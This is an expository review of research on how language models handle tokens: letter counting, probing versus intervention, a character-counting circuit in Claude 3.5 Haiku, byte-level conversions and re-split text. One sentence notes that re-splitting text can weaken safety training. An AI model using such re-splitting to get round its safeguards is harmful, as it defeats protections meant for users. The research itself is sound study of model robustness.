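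When Garcia restricted Qwen3-8B to answering with a digit from 1 to 9, it counted letters correctly 49.3 percent of the time, while a probe was right 96.8 percent of the time. Retraining only the output matrix's nine digit rows raised the model's accuracy to 98.0 percent. But those rows are a linear classifier applied to the last hidden state, so retraining them is much like training another probe. The result confirms that the count can be read from that state, but it doesn't explain why the model failed to use it. On a different task, counting things mentioned in a passage, the retraining raised digit-only accuracy to 60.7 percent, but the model was never right when it could write any token, as in ordinary writing.

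Changing the count that a probe reads is a more direct test of whether the model uses that count. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) ran this test on six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters that had to count identical items. Probes could read the count at every depth examined. But when Dai and Fan edited the hidden state at the last token of the prompt so that the probe would read a different number, the model's answer almost never changed.

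Copying in the entire final-layer state from another prompt did change the first token of the answer, even when Dai and Fan restored the probe's direction to its original value. The answer therefore depended on other parts of the hidden state, and a probe can read a count from a direction that has no effect on the answer at that point. In three of the six models, edits across all the items in the middle layers did change the answer, so some of what the probes read was used earlier in the computation.

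Dai and Fan also looked at lists too long for the models to count. Probes of the early layers still predicted larger numbers for longer lists, but probes did not recover the exact count from any layer tested. The models had only a rough indication of the length, so the last layers had no correct answer to suppress.

Datta and colleagues didn't edit the counts that their probes read. Their results show that hidden states contain enough information to work out how often a letter occurs, but not that the model has worked it out. Their models were also small by current standards and had to answer in one step, so the results are weak evidence about larger models or models that reason in writing.

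### Counting the characters in a line

Models can also keep track of a character count and use it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and scanned articles.

In one prompt, the earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters per line. The current line ends with "atomic number 13, also called" and is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make it 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. To decide, the model needs the length of the current line, the limit and the length of the next word, but it receives only token numbers.

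The computation begins with the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. Attention heads in the first layer then estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens by four, the average token length, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The five most important heads together explain 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and adding the second layer's heads raises this to 97 percent.

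As the line gets longer, the model's hidden state moves along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Storing the count this way, rather than as a single quantity that grows with the line, keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without requiring very large values. Gurnee and colleagues also found ten features, each active over one stretch of the curve. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

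A similar curve represents the width of the previous lines. Some attention heads rotate the two curves so that they match when the current line is slightly shorter than the limit. Several heads do this with different offsets, because a single head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Near the end of the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write. It represents the two in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

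Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the hidden states. Removing the six dimensions that contain the curve made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, replacing the part of the hidden state that represents 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break. The model therefore uses this count to produce its output.

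They also used their account to find inputs that would mislead the model. Some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which can mark a new starting point for a line in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a strong effect were mostly related to code.

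The researchers first tried to understand the model with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. A linear probe predicted the number of characters in the line with an R² of 0.985, but this accuracy did not reveal that the model represents the number on a curve rather than along a straight line.

Line-breaking is easier than letter counting in some ways, because it requires only the length of each token, not its letters, and an approximate count is often good enough. Probes for the exact count had a typical error of about five characters. Models also get far more practice at line-breaking from ordinary text, because every line break in a document with fixed-width lines depends on the character count, while questions about the letters in a word are rare. This difference in training could plausibly explain why the character count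 reaches the output in one task and not in the other, though none of these studies tested this explanation.

Other experiments gave less uniform results. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a similar curve at layer 5 had little effect on narrower lines but increased line-breaking errors as the lines got wider. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up with open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

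### A shared countdown circuit

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a close counterpart of Claude's line-breaking mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, on a different task. Two of the three researchers also worked on the line-breaking study. They asked the model for sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For lengths up to ten words, it almost always wrote exactly the right number of words.

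To find where the model uses the length, they took pairs of prompts that asked for different lengths but the same final word. They copied hidden states from the prompt for the shorter sentence into the run for the longer one, at the token "-word" in phrases like "10-word". Copying at about layers 4 to 18 made the model much more likely to write the final word at the shorter length. Copying after layer 18 had almost no effect, so the model must have passed the information on by then.

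Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length from that token. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third just before the end. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length, like the output of the heads in Claude that detect the end of a line.

The model uses the same heads when it has to infer the length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it prompts with two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. They then replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with strings of 10 to 24 characters. After this change, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The target length and the current position lie on two matching curves, as in Claude.

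Dunefsky and colleagues looked for other uses of the circuit by building probes from the heads' outputs and running them on web text and chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences and cells in text tables. They also responded to most of the tokens in a haiku, whose lines have a fixed number of syllables. The researchers selected these examples by hand and did not patch the heads in them, so the evidence that the model relies on the circuit is weaker here than for the sentences and random strings.

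## Changing the units: tests of whether tokens are the cause

Models can count characters and words with enough practice in training, so errors with letters might come from a lack of practice rather than from tokens hiding the letters. To separate these explanations, researchers have changed the tokens while keeping as much else as possible the same. Some split the input to a trained model differently, some changed how a model learns about its tokens, and others replaced the tokenizer.

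### Re-splitting the input of a finished model

Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same questions split into its usual tokens and into tokens they expected to suit the task better. They did not change the text or the model's weights.

In the counting task, the model counted how many times the most common letter appeared in a word of 5 to 10 letters that its tokenizer normally keeps whole. For the acronym task, it had to write five words whose first letters spelled a random string such as "isman". For the code task, it had to choose which of four descriptions fitted a program. The arithmetic task used ten-digit numbers. The researchers split the input into single characters for every task except arithmetic. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores.

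| Task | Usual tokens | New tokens | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 66.5% | 73.5% | 21% |
| Acronyms | 49.7% | 57.4% | 15% |
| Describing code | 68.6% | 82.9% | 46% |
| Arithmetic | 36.5% | 70.2% | 53% |

Splitting words into single-letter tokens, which makes the letters visible to the model, removed only about a fifth of the counting errors. Hidden letters may cause a larger share than this suggests, because single-letter tokens are unfamiliar to the model and lower its scores on most ordinary benchmarks. Xu and Ma's models counted no better after the same change.

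Zheng and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected the new tokens to help. On CUTE, the benchmark of spelling and editing tasks, single-character tokens lowered the same model's score from 68.0 to 52.7 percent. Six of CUTE's 14 tasks are about whole words, where seeing individual letters doesn't help, so the average doesn't show whether the model also did worse on the letter tasks.

In the arithmetic task, Zheng and colleagues changed only the token boundaries. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into 100 | 000 | 0. The researchers grouped them from the right, as people do when they write 1,000,000. The table shows both groupings for one of their questions, 8492079913 + 4877278482.

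| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| Sum | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

When digits are grouped from the right, the model can add one pair of tokens at a time. The last pair gives 913 + 482 = 1,395, so it writes 395 and carries 1. The next gives 79 + 278 + 1 = 358. Then 492 + 877 = 1,369, so it writes 369 and carries 1, and finally 8 + 4 + 1 = 13.

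When digits are grouped from the left, the two ten-digit numbers line up, but their eleven-digit sum does not. The first pair gives 849 + 487 = 1,336, but the first token of the answer contains only the 133. The 6 is in the next token, 693, whose other two digits come from the second pair. The value of a token also depends on the length of the number. "849" stands for 8.49 billion at the start of a ten-digit number but 849 million at the start of a nine-digit number.

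The model may still have grouped the digits in its answers from the left, because Zheng and colleagues found that models generally write in their usual tokens however the input is split. If so, the improvement came from the clearer place values in the question. The improvement can't have come from making individual digits visible, since both versions use four tokens and hide the digits in groups of up to three. The model may also have been more familiar with groups from the right, which occur in numbers written with commas. Even so, the result is strong evidence that badly placed boundaries can cause errors.

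### Learning the letters during training

A finished model has already learned whatever its training text revealed about spelling. To see how tokens affect that learning, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues trained small models on 19 artificial tasks, 7 about words and 12 about letters, in *The Strawberry Problem* (2025). In one letter task, the model removes every "r" from a sentence, so "Strawberries are red and sweet" becomes "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet". Despite the paper's title, none of the tasks involves counting.

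Most of the experiments used invented vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 random strings instead of English words. Each string was one token, and all the strings in a vocabulary had the same length of 4, 6 or 8 letters. When a task altered a string, for example by removing a letter, the result was spelled out in single letters. A model could therefore learn a token's spelling only by comparing the tasks' inputs and outputs.

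The models learned the word tasks fairly easily. On the letter tasks, their accuracy stayed near zero for much of training and then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer.

Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added. Here the links join tokens to the letters they contain. Training reveals a few links at a time, and the model starts to generalize once it has learned enough of them to connect the network. The number of training steps this takes should be proportional to

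√(V × K)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and K is the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

They also tested a version of the model with an added small network that reads the letters of each token and makes them available to the main model. The main model still received and produced the same tokens. The table shows how many training steps each version needed before it began to succeed at the letter tasks when tokens were four letters long.

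| Main model | Vocabulary | Tokens only | Tokens and letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 8,192 | Over 750,000 | 77,000 |
| 10 million parameters | 16,384 | Over 750,000 | 110,000 |
| 45 million parameters | 8,192 | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 45 million parameters | 16,384 | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 150 million parameters | 8,192 | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 150 million parameters | 16,384 | 110,000 | 45,000 |

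For the two larger models without letters, doubling the vocabulary multiplied the delay by 1.44 and 1.36, close to the prediction. The extra network had only about a million parameters, but without it a model needed 15 times as many parameters to learn the letter tasks about as quickly. Hiding the letters therefore greatly slowed learning in this setting but did not prevent it.

Random strings lack most of the clues to spelling that English provides, so these delays can't be applied directly to commercial models. But even when Cosma and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, their small model that wasn't given letters never learned which characters the tokens contained.

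Sims and colleagues gave models more evidence about spelling without adding a network. Their method, STOCHASTOK, tokenizes the training text as usual, then repeatedly picks a random token and, if possible, replaces it with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same text. With the toy tokenizer for "hothouse", for example, "house" could become hou | se, and a later step could split "hou" into h | ou or ho | u. The method usually makes one attempt for every ten tokens in the text. The model therefore encounters the same word tokenized in several ways, as happens naturally with the variants of "dictionary".

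They trained one 50-million-parameter model with this random splitting and one without it. They then trained both, using the ordinary tokenizer, on word games such as choosing the longest of four words or the one with the most n's. The model that had seen random splits soon answered almost perfectly, while the other never reached high accuracy. Random splitting did not lower scores on standard language benchmarks. The result was similar for a model of 275 million parameters.

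Both models received the same tokens in the word games, so the difference came from what they had learned earlier. Random splits can also help a model that was first trained without them. Sims and colleagues trained GPT-2 for a further 7,000 steps with random splits, and it then learned the word games much better. The same number of extra steps with ordinary tokens made no difference. However, the games were multiple choice, which is easier than writing out an edited word.

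*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes a way to put the spelling directly into each token's embedding. The new embedding is

e(t) = ½ [e_tok(t) + (1/α) Σ R(bᵢ, i)]

Here e_tok(t) is the ordinary embedding of token t, and bᵢ is the token's i-th byte. The function R looks up a learned list of numbers for that byte and rotates it by an amount that depends on the byte's position. The sum covers the first 16 bytes, and α scales it to about the same size as the ordinary embedding. For "berry", the sum includes "r" twice, at positions three and four, so the repeated letter affects the embedding.

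Adding spelling more than doubled the model's accuracy at counting letters. Its accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose less, from 10.3 to 16.2 percent. Neither version could reverse a word, and both usually wrote it forwards instead, so access to the letters was not enough to enable the model to rearrange them.

The spelling also improved predictions of ordinary text, by about as much as 8 percent more computation would have. The test loss, which measures errors in predicting text, was 2.912 without the spelling and 2.897 with it. Most of this improvement didn't depend on the spelling being correct, since the loss was 2.901 when the researchers gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random. The better predictions are therefore weak evidence that hiding letters inside tokens harms ordinary language modelling.

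### Converting models to read bytes

A tokenizer that produces single bytes gives each letter of English text its own token, so no letters are hidden. This doesn't help with every problem blamed on tokens, since TokSuite's byte-level model lost slightly more accuracy than average on compounds. Training a large byte-level model from scratch also takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to convert existing models.

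LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announces a paper in *Nature* on this approach, called *byteification*. According to the university, byteification takes less than one percent of the training that a byte-level model would normally need and largely preserves the original model's performance.

In *Introducing Bolmo* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) describes how it and its collaborators used byteification to turn its Olmo 3 model into one called Bolmo. A small network first processes the individual bytes. Another component predicts where to divide them into *patches*, groups of bytes of varying length, and combines each patch into one list of numbers. The original Olmo 3 transformer then processes the patches much as it processed tokens, and a final network converts the results back into bytes.

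To convert the model, the researchers first froze the transformer and trained only the new parts to imitate the original, using text equivalent to 9.8 billion tokens. They then trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion.

Ai2 reports that the 7-billion-parameter Bolmo scored nearly 20 percentage points higher than Olmo 3 on a combined measure of character tasks. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, report a much smaller difference on CUTE alone, where Bolmo scored 78.6 percent and its "equivalent subword-level counterpart" scored 72.9 percent. They don't explain what makes the two models equivalent.

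Bolmo's conversion also included training on character tasks, which Edman and Fraser put at 21 million tokens, or 0.04 percent of the additional training. A comparison with the original Olmo 3 therefore combines the effects of using bytes and of this training. If the counterpart had the same character training, the gap of about 6 points is a better estimate of the effect of using bytes.

After the conversion, Bolmo scored 31.1 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 35.4 percent for Olmo 3. Ai2 then added the weight changes from an instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3, which raised Bolmo's score to 67.4 percent, about the same as that version's 66.9 percent. Bolmo also generates text more slowly, at about 125 bytes per second instead of 150.

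Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a larger and newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, without grouping its bytes into patches. The model's vocabulary already had a token for each byte, so they deleted nearly all the others, reducing the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. They then continued training for about 1,430 GPU-hours. None of this training targeted particular benchmarks, so any improvement is less likely than Bolmo's to come from practice on the test tasks.

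Without reasoning, the converted model's score on CUTE rose from 75.2 to 84.0 percent, so it made about a third fewer errors. Its scores in mathematics and programming changed little. It generated text at a quarter to a fifth of the original speed and lost some knowledge of Chinese. Its accuracy at choosing characters that sound alike fell from 96.5 to 57.5 percent, because each character had become three bytes and the model had to relearn the facts associated with it.

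In a small test of 22 languages, the original model translated and answered questions adequately in 21, but the converted model did so in only 11. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to the additional training, which used only Chinese and English. These side effects make it harder to tell whether the tokens caused every difference between the two models.

### Errors that remain when the letters are visible

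The converted Qwen model was still much worse at editing letters than at editing words. The table compares matching CUTE tasks, all without reasoning.

| Task | Letters, original | Letters, bytes | Words, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 83.8% | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Deleting | 67.5% | 82.8% | 96.2% |
| Substituting | 37.2% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Inserting | 21.2% | 44.2% | 98.2% |
| Swapping | 11.0% | 22.5% | 92.8% |

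The model did better on every letter task when it read bytes, but it still got more than three quarters of the letter swaps wrong. Its high scores on words suggest that it understood the instructions but had too little practice applying them to letters, which it had rarely received individually before the conversion.

Experiments with models trained on bytes from the start support this explanation. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level and ordinary models on roughly the same amount of text, then gave both kinds further training that included CUTE-style tasks. The byte-level models scored between 99.2 and 99.9 percent on CUTE, and the ordinary ones between 69.9 and 80.8 percent. Even the smallest byte-level model, with 200 million parameters, did better than an ordinary model with 3 billion.

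Practice alone therefore didn't make up for the hidden letters in these ordinary models, but it removed almost all the errors in the byte-level models, where the letters were visible. The byte-level models' input was also about four times as long, so they did more computation on the same text, which may explain some of the difference.

Edman and Fraser also varied how much of the training was devoted to these tasks. They trained models of about 400 million parameters on ordinary text, then trained them further with 500 examples of each CUTE task that had training data. When the further training contained only these examples, the byte-level model scored 97.5 percent and the ordinary one 46.4 percent. When the examples made up only 1 percent of it, the scores fell to 55.8 and 33.1 percent. Access to individual letters made the tasks easier to learn, but even the byte-level model needed training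 concentrated on the tasks to do them well.

Performance also depended on whether the letters remained available inside the model. Edman and Fraser tested models that read bytes but did most of their processing on whole words, an arrangement similar to Bolmo's patches. The model closest to Bolmo scored 92.0 percent after training only on CUTE tasks. When those tasks made up 1 percent of the training, it scored 17.8 percent, worse than the ordinary model.

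In a smaller model of this kind, ten of the twelve layers worked only on whole words, and its average score was 0.1 percent. When the researchers let the attention blocks in those layers work on individual letters again, the average rose to 44.0 percent. Doing the same for the feed-forward blocks raised it only to 2.6 percent. A model therefore seems to need to attend to individual letters throughout its layers, not just receive them as input. This may be one reason Bolmo still makes errors on CUTE.

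Language models typically read Amharic as bytes, because their tokenizers have no merges for its script. Edman and Fraser describe earlier work in which ordinary language models scored close to 100 percent on character tasks in Amharic when given a few worked examples, even though their training contained very little Amharic. The models didn't need to have memorized Amharic spelling, because the bytes were already in the input.

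Reasoning can compensate for hidden letters without any change to the tokenizer. When Zhang and colleagues let both the original Qwen and the version converted to bytes reason before answering, the gap between them on CUTE shrank from 8.8 points to 1.8, with the original at 89.4 percent and the converted model at 91.2. On counting Chinese characters, conversion to bytes raised accuracy from 12.0 to 36.5 percent without reasoning, while letting the original model reason raised it to 93 percent.

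## Reading text cut into unfamiliar tokens

Models can often follow text split into single-letter tokens, even though their tokenizers almost never split ordinary words this way. Researchers have measured how much of their ability models keep when text is split in unfamiliar ways, and have tested whether models detect anything unusual.

### Re-splitting compared with typing errors

Jain, Day and Can (2026) write in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* that re-splitting text changes only the tokens, whereas typing errors can change the token boundaries, the clues to the intended word, and even the meaning at once.

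Zheng and colleagues re-split text in two main ways. Character-level tokenization makes every character a separate token. Random tokenization either keeps each canonical token whole or breaks it into smaller tokens from the vocabulary, with every possible result equally likely. With the toy tokenizer, random tokenization can produce 16 of the 35 sequences for "hothouse", because each token in ho | th | ou | se can either stay whole or become two letters. It can't produce hot | house, which joins letters across the canonical boundaries, so these experiments test the effect of smaller tokens but not of better-placed boundaries.

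### How much performance models keep

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, including science questions, trivia and mathematics. The table shows each model's average score on re-split text as a percentage of its score with the usual tokens.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
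| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did best with their usual tokens also kept the most, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

These percentages overstate robustness on multiple-choice questions, because a model can score points by guessing. On COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per question, single-character tokens reduced OLMo-2's score from 93.8 to 60.2 percent. It kept 64 percent of its score, but much less of its advantage over guessing:

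(60.2 − 50) / (93.8 − 50) = 23 percent

By the same measure, Qwen-2.5 kept 84 percent of its advantage.

All three models kept more of their performance on questions that required a written answer than on multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because models write in their usual tokens, so a longer answer gives them some familiar text to build on.

The researchers varied how finely the text was split by making the tokenizer skip merges at random, with a probability between 10 and 90 percent. Performance generally fell as the token sequence got longer relative to the canonical one.

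Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found a similar decline on word games about letters. After they trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters on the games in its usual tokens, randomly splitting the test questions reduced its accuracy by 29.8 percent. Finer splits make more letters visible, but the harm from unfamiliar tokens evidently outweighed that benefit. When they trained the model on randomly split games instead, its accuracy stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions.

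An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 11.5 points on the same games when given ten worked examples in its usual tokens, but only 1.2 to 5.2 points on six ordinary benchmarks. Splitting the worked examples at random as well reduced its loss on the games to 5.7 points.

The effects of individual splits vary widely around averages like these. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) split one token at a time in twenty sentences, at 526 different places in total. After each split, they measured the probability that the base model OLMo-2-7B assigned to a chosen continuation. The median split lowered this probability by about 10 percent, but 39.2 percent of splits raised it. The most harmful split made the continuation more than 50 times less likely.

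They also made up to 20 random splits in each of sixteen sentences. More splits made the continuation less likely for every sentence, but at different rates. The general decline accounted for 36 percent of the variation, differences between sentences for 43 percent, and the choice of which tokens to split for 21 percent. The number of added tokens is therefore only a rough guide to how far the likelihood will fall for a particular text. Re-splitting can also weaken the effects of safety training.

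### Differences between languages

Most of these experiments used English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Poulami Ghosh and Preethi Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six tasks. The table shows the average drop in score as a percentage of the score with the usual tokens.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
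|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Random splits lowered Llama's score by about twice the 12.3 percent that Zheng and colleagues found in English, although the two studies used different tasks. Scores in English were among the more stable. As the splits became finer, Llama's scores fell steeply in German, French and Portuguese. Qwen's score in English stayed close to its usual level however fine the splits were, but its scores fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

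Ghosh and Jyothi connect these differences to *fragmentation*, the average number of tokens per word that a tokenizer normally produces. They report that languages with more fragmented words are more sensitive to re-splitting, but their analysis of individual science questions only partly supports this. Fragmentation predicted errors on re-split questions in English and Chinese, with regression coefficients of −1.11 and −0.97, but the coefficients for Basque and Italian were only about −0.14. They acknowledge that they did not separate fragmentation from other possible causes, such as the amount of training text in each language.

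Re-splitting usually makes the input longer, which could itself cause errors. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions using only sequences within 5 percent of the canonical length. With sequences up to 5 percent longer, scores still fell by an average of about 2.8 points across 24 languages, so length doesn't fully explain the errors. Scores fell by 7.8 points in Hungarian and 0.1 in English, and rose slightly in French.

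A model can also seem robust because its tokenizer leaves little text to re-split. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical sentence has about 13 valid tokenizations, compared with more than 10^59 for Gemma's. Single-character tokens lowered Qwen's score on the Gujarati science questions by 1.5 points and Gemma's by 10.4. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

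They also trained Qwen3-8B on English science questions, giving it up to 30 tokenizations of each. The average score across languages on randomly split questions rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent. The score with the usual tokens rose by about as much, from 78.3 to 81.8 percent, so the relative loss from re-splitting stayed at about 8.6 percent. The training made the model better at the questions but not noticeably less sensitive to how they were tokenized, although they describe it as an effective remedy.

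### How models learn to tolerate re-splitting

Jain and colleagues say a model has retokenization symmetry if it treats every tokenization of a text identically. They found that models acquire this symmetry gradually and only in part.

They gave OLMo-2-7B programming prompts at several stages of its initial training and compared the hidden states at the last token, with and without re-splitting:

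x = h(re-split) − h(canonical)

A model with perfect symmetry would have x = 0. In the early and middle layers, both the average displacement and its variation shrank considerably during training, but neither reached zero. Typing errors produced a similar pattern, so the model may have been learning to handle irregular text in general rather than anything specific about tokens.

Ghosh and Jyothi also found that hidden states remain sensitive to the split. They used the final hidden state at the last token of a sentence to pick out that sentence's translation from among other sentences. Re-splitting made the matching less accurate for all three of their models. But the model also uses that state to predict the next token, so a change in it doesn't necessarily mean the model represents the sentence's meaning differently.

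In another experiment, Jain and colleagues tested whether OLMo-2-7B could use a re-split passage to predict the same passage in its usual tokens. The prompt stated that the two texts were identical. They measured *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the token that comes next. With no earlier copy in the prompt, surprisal averaged about 2.5 nats per token, a typical probability of 8 percent. With the re-split copy, it averaged about 0.06 nats, a typical probability of 94 percent, which was nearly as good as with a copy in the usual tokens. The model could evidently match almost every re-split word to its usual form.

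Solving a problem stated in re-split text was harder. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, OLMo-2's success with re-split prompts rose early in initial training and then sharply during *supervised fine-tuning*. In this first stage of instruction tuning, a model learns from sample responses. Success with ordinary prompts rose at the same stages, so much of the improvement probably came from better programming ability. Stronger models from other companies also tended to do better on re-split prompts, and re-splitting reduced Qwen3-8B's success the least.

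The finished OLMo-2 model failed more often on re-split prompts than on prompts with typing errors, even though re-splitting left the text unchanged. The two changes differed in severity, since each typing error altered one letter, while re-splitting could break a word into many pieces.

### Base models that write misspelled words

Base models do much worse than instruction-tuned models at writing answers to re-split text. Zheng and colleagues gave OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 models ordinary requests split into single-character tokens. They scored spelling as the share of words in the response that were among the 10,000 most common in English. Neither base model scored above 0.317. One, asked for a recipe, began "I aam glade tio hear" and later wrote "gauests" and "hoome", so it had apparently identified the topic of the request, entertaining guests at home. Most of the improvement in later versions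 came from supervised fine-tuning.

Zheng and colleagues propose that base and instruction-tuned models both understand re-split text but treat it as full of misspellings. A base model produces more misspellings because it has learned to continue text in the same style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

Models could have learned from their training text to associate small tokens with misspellings. Tokenizers often split a misspelled word, such as "dicionary", into small pieces, but they rarely split correctly spelled common words so finely.

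Zheng and colleagues trained the base model Llama-3.2-1B on instructions and responses, then repeated the training with one change at a time to find out which part of instruction tuning makes the difference. The table shows the spelling scores for the standard training and for the two changes that removed its benefit.

| Training | Spelling score |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions and responses | 0.786 |
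| No markers separating the instruction from the response | 0.070 |
| Responses cut in two, with the first part in place of the instruction | 0.181 |

Two other changes did little harm. The model still wrote coherent answers when it was also trained to predict the instructions, and when plain "Question:" and "Answer:" labels replaced the usual markers.

These results fit the imitation explanation. When the researchers cut a response in two, both parts had the same style, so the model learned to continue in the style of the first. When they removed the markers, nothing indicated where the instruction ended and a new style could begin. A question-and-answer format alone is not enough, because the original base models also received requests in that format and still failed. A model seems to need training in which the text after the marker differs from the text before it. The researchers tested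 only one small model, though, and without markers it may have tried to continue the instruction instead of answering it.

### Telling an odd split from a misspelling

Zheng and colleagues then tested more directly whether models treat oddly split words as misspellings. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 500 random words from a list of common English words.

In the first test, each model had to repeat a word, such as "revelation", that was split into single-character tokens. The base model repeated 90.8 percent of the words correctly and the instruction-tuned model 92.0 percent. The base model's garbled answers therefore don't come from a failure to recognize the words. This agrees with the finding in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) that models rebuild whole words in their hidden states from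 single characters.

However, the instruction was to repeat each word "while correcting any typos". A model that took the re-split "revelation" for a misspelling would therefore give the same answer as one that read it as correctly spelled. The test shows that the models could identify the word, but not how they judged its spelling.

In the second test, the models had to choose which of two words was misspelled. One word, such as "farmer", was spelled correctly but split into single-character tokens. The other, such as "farme", was tokenized as usual but misspelled by adding, removing or replacing one letter at random. The models first saw ten worked examples, including "guarantees" and "garantees". The base model chose correctly 48.2 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

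Zheng and colleagues treat both scores as random. That is reasonable for the base model, but the instruction-tuned model scored 55.8 percent, and someone guessing on 500 questions would do that well only about once in 200 attempts. The instruction-tuned model may have had a slight ability to tell the two apart.

A model that could do the task should have scored far above 50 percent if it read the re-split word as normal, and far below 50 percent if it treated odd splits as worse mistakes than real misspellings. Zheng and colleagues interpret a score near 50 percent as a sign that both words look about equally misspelled to the model. But that score also fits a model that found the question too difficult, or that favoured one answer letter regardless of the words. Ruling this out would require the models' scores on the same questions with both words in their usual tokens, which Zheng and colleagues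 do not report. They also didn't pair a correct word in its usual tokens with a correct word split into single characters. If models consistently picked the second one as misspelled, that would be better evidence that odd splits look like spelling mistakes to them.

The base models' misspelled answers make the interpretation more plausible, because they suggest that the models detected something irregular in the input. But neither test shows that a model recognizes tokenization as the cause. To do that, it would have to treat the word as correctly spelled but unusually split. Ordinary training gives it little reason to learn this distinction, because when a familiar word appears in unfamiliar tokens, its spelling usually is different.

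### Whether a failed choice rules out an internal signal

The models could score poorly on the misspelling test even if their hidden states distinguish the two words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models' knowledge of language both by asking direct questions, such as which of two sentences is grammatical, and by checking which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Direct questions generally gave worse results, and Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

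This may matter particularly for small models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that a test's extra demands can hide what these models can do. In the misspelling test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to judge two words, compare them and convert the result into a letter, and it could have failed at any of these steps.

*Inside-Out* (2025) provides a similar example with factual questions. A linear classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct ranked candidate answers more accurately than any tested method that used only the model's output probabilities. As with the letter-count probes, the classifier may have combined information that the model itself never combines.

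Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons that respond differently to misspellings and odd splits. They gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". They then prepared two altered versions of each definition. One had a random letter or digit inserted, so that "young" became "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into you | neg. The other kept the correct spelling but used the same number of tokens, such as y | oung. They scored each neuron by

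Δ = s(misspelled) − max[s(unaltered), s(re-split)]

where s is the neuron's average activity at the altered words and just before the answer. A high score means that the neuron is more active for misspellings than for either correct version, so a greater number of tokens can't explain the difference.

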